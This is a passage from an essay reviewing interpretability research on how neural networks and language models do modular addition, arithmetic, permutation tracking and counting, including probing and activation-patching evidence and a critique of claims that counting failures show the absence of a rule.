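*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as versions of one strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though less sharply than an exact remainder would, and the circles together leave only one. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points still to be visited in a queue or a linked list.

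Whether two networks use the same procedure therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. With the register, for example, a network could drop the tens digit after every instruction or keep the whole number until the end. Both methods apply the instructions in order, but they store different numbers. A broad description may be enough to predict whether a network will be right on new items, but predicting which items will be hardest for it can require the details, as with opposite pairs in Pizza.

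An unsuitable analysis can also make an orderly method look messy. Researchers studying multiplication with remainders had found activity at every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. A suitable tool reveals that the network converts multiplication into addition. For example, after division by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6 = 12.

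Published explanations can also be wrong. McCracken and colleagues write that one team extended the Clock idea to networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list), but another team later found a different kind of circuit in models trained under identical conditions.

### Addition in general-purpose models

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text have proved harder to explain. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Patching showed that a small share of the neurons in the middle and late layers were responsible for most of the arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as the first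 number being even. The paper calls the combination a "bag of heuristics" and distinguishes it from both an algorithm and memorized answers.

To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy fits the idea that several rules support each answer. But the researchers chose the types of rule from patterns they could recognize, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

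Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama-3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line for overall size. They argue that the models add by rotating these circles, as in Clock. When they replaced the activity of important neurons in GPT-J with formulas based on this idea, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real activity. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they say Clock may be one of several methods working together.

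The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 implements a narrow rule and also marks one position on a circle that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. Neither account involves adding column by column and carrying, nor do the two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59. In all these open models, a number such as 226 is a single token, so they have no separate digits to work through. Models that read one digit at a time may add differently.

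Llama-3.1-8B got 98% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, and GPT-J got 80.5%. These scores alone would not have shown how the models add. Llama's score fits exact addition with a few slips and a collection of overlapping rules equally well.

*Assign and Add* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a reusable step. The small model it studies appears to use the same addition circuit whether the prompt contains plain numbers or variables with assigned values. Part of the evidence is that the model's activations just before the final layer are very similar when the sum is the same. Like a probe's success, this similarity shows what the model represents, but doesn't establish that the model uses that representation.

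### Swapped objects and school mathematics

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to follow permutations. The task is like watching someone repeatedly rearrange a row of cups and then saying where each cup is. Each model learned one of two mechanisms. The first merges neighboring rearrangements in parallel, as in the pairwise method that Liu and colleagues proved a transformer could use. The second starts by computing parity, which is whether the rearrangements amount to an odd or an even number of swaps. This rules out half the possible orders, and the model then uses merging to choose among the rest.

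Models with either mechanism can do well on sequences like those in training, but the first mechanism generalizes better to longer ones. A high in-distribution score therefore isn't enough to predict how well a model will handle longer sequences. The second mechanism also exploits a gap in the task, because doing part of the work narrows down the answer. Li, Guo and Andreas could steer models toward one mechanism or the other by first training them on a related task, so the difference lies in the networks and not just in how the researchers described them.

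Internal evidence and tests agree better in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024), by Ye, Xu and colleagues. They trained small transformers to write step-by-step solutions to generated word problems in the style of school mathematics. Each problem describes several quantities, some of which depend on others and some of which don't affect the answer. Models trained on problems with up to 15 operations remained accurate on problems with more than 20, so they can't have relied on stored solutions or on rules that work only at the training lengths.

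Before a model wrote the first step of its solution, a probe could identify which quantities the answer depended on. This fits the written solutions, which rarely included unnecessary calculations. When the probe indicated that the model had wrongly marked a quantity as necessary, the model tended to calculate it needlessly. This makes it more plausible that the models used the information, but the evidence is still correlational, and patching would be a more direct test.

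### Counting until failure

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) is the largest study to combine answers with internal evidence, and it uses an even simpler task. Dai and Fan tested 126 versions of language models with tools switched off. In each prompt, the model had to count how many times a letter appeared in a list such as "a, a, a, a".

The test starts with lists of about 32 items. At each stage, it picks 16 random lengths within 20% of a central value. If the model's average error is below 5% of that value, the lists get longer. Otherwise, the test searches for the longest length at which the model still passes. Dai and Fan call the result the model's counting capacity. A model could pass without counting exactly, since the average error at around 1,000 items can be almost 50. But they found that models counted exactly over a range of lengths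 and then failed suddenly.

Every model failed on texts far shorter than the longest it could accept. Beyond that point, the answers were often round numbers, such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. About 5% of all outputs contained no valid single number. Changing the repeated letter or the separator shifted the capacity of several models, sometimes even when the number of tokens barely changed.

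Versions that reasoned before answering often used several times as many tokens, but their capacities rose only slightly or fell. GPT-5.4 mini also counted less accurately when it had to answer a reasoning or programming question at the same time. Keeping a second count reduced its accuracy less, which suggests the difficulty of the other task mattered more than the length of the prompt.

*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports another form of failure in models that interpret images. These models also count exactly within a range that differs from model to model, but beyond it they mostly give numbers that are too low.

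Dai and Fan then studied the internals of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. It counted correctly up to 26 items, made its first error at 27, and soon settled on answers such as 60 and 100. A probe found a direction in the activations along which the model's position moved steadily as the count rose, but this pattern broke down at the same point as the answers. Even when the researchers supplied the correct answer up to a given token, the model often no longer preferred the correct next token.

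Patching showed that the model used count information. The researchers took a prompt with ten items and replaced its activations with those from lists of 1 to 26 items, stretching or compressing them to fit. Replacing the activations of the listed items changed the answer most around layer 31. Replacing only those of the last token before the answer changed it at a much later layer, around 51. The model seems to build up a signal along the list and then move it to the last token before the answer.

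In 40 trials with lists beyond the limit, the researchers set that signal by hand, moving the activations to where the steady pattern predicted, but this didn't reliably restore the right answer. The direction they had found was therefore only part of what a correct answer required. Other features related to the count changed with the letter and the separator.

### No counting rule, or a rule with limited storage?

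Dai and Fan conclude that the models don't stably apply a learned rule. They compare the models' method to counting on fingers, because it relies on a limited set of internal states that runs out.

But a child who counts on ten fingers follows a rule, giving each object the next finger, and fails at eleven because there are no fingers left. Any device with a fixed amount of memory has a largest number it can count to, so a limit can't show that a rule is missing. The sudden collapse doesn't show it either, because a counter that runs out of states would also fail suddenly. The guesses that follow show what a model does after it loses count, but not how it counted before.

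The sensitivity to letters and separators is better evidence for their conclusion. A general counting rule should treat "a" and "x" alike, and Gemma's features suggest that the model doesn't use one counter for every kind of list. It could still have several counters with different limits, or one that gets a clearer signal from some lists than from others. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a single, fully general rule than against the model having any procedure.

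The right answers within the range are also weak evidence of counting, because there is only one list of each length for a given letter and separator. A model could handle every list of up to 26 items by storing 26 answers, so a stored table can't be ruled out as too large, as it can for long register items. A model could also use the position of the last letter, since a list with twice as many items is about twice as long. The signal that Dai and Fan found along the list is compatible with both counting and a record of position.

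Lists that mix two letters would be harder to answer in these ways. There are more than a million ways to arrange "a" and "b" in 20 places, and the list's length doesn't determine the number of a's. Dai and Fan's second task is closer to this. Models had to count the records in which a key matched the innermost item of a nested path. The best model stayed within the error limit up to 416 matches, and performance then collapsed in the same way. This makes a simple table implausible, but the number of non-matching records rose with the number of matches, so the model may still have used the prompt's length.

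We also can't tell from the internal evidence which of the two readings is right. Dai and Fan fitted the steady direction in Gemma to lists that the model had counted correctly. When the pattern breaks down on longer lists, the count may be gone, or the model may represent it in a way that the original fit can't detect. Either way, the drop in the model's preference for the right answer shows that it can no longer use the count.

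A direct test would give the model more storage by prompting it to divide a long list into groups of 20, write down the number in each group and add the subtotals. If the model has a counting rule but limited storage, it should then be able to count much longer lists. The results for reasoning models don't answer this question, because the number of tokens a model writes doesn't show whether it kept a running tally.
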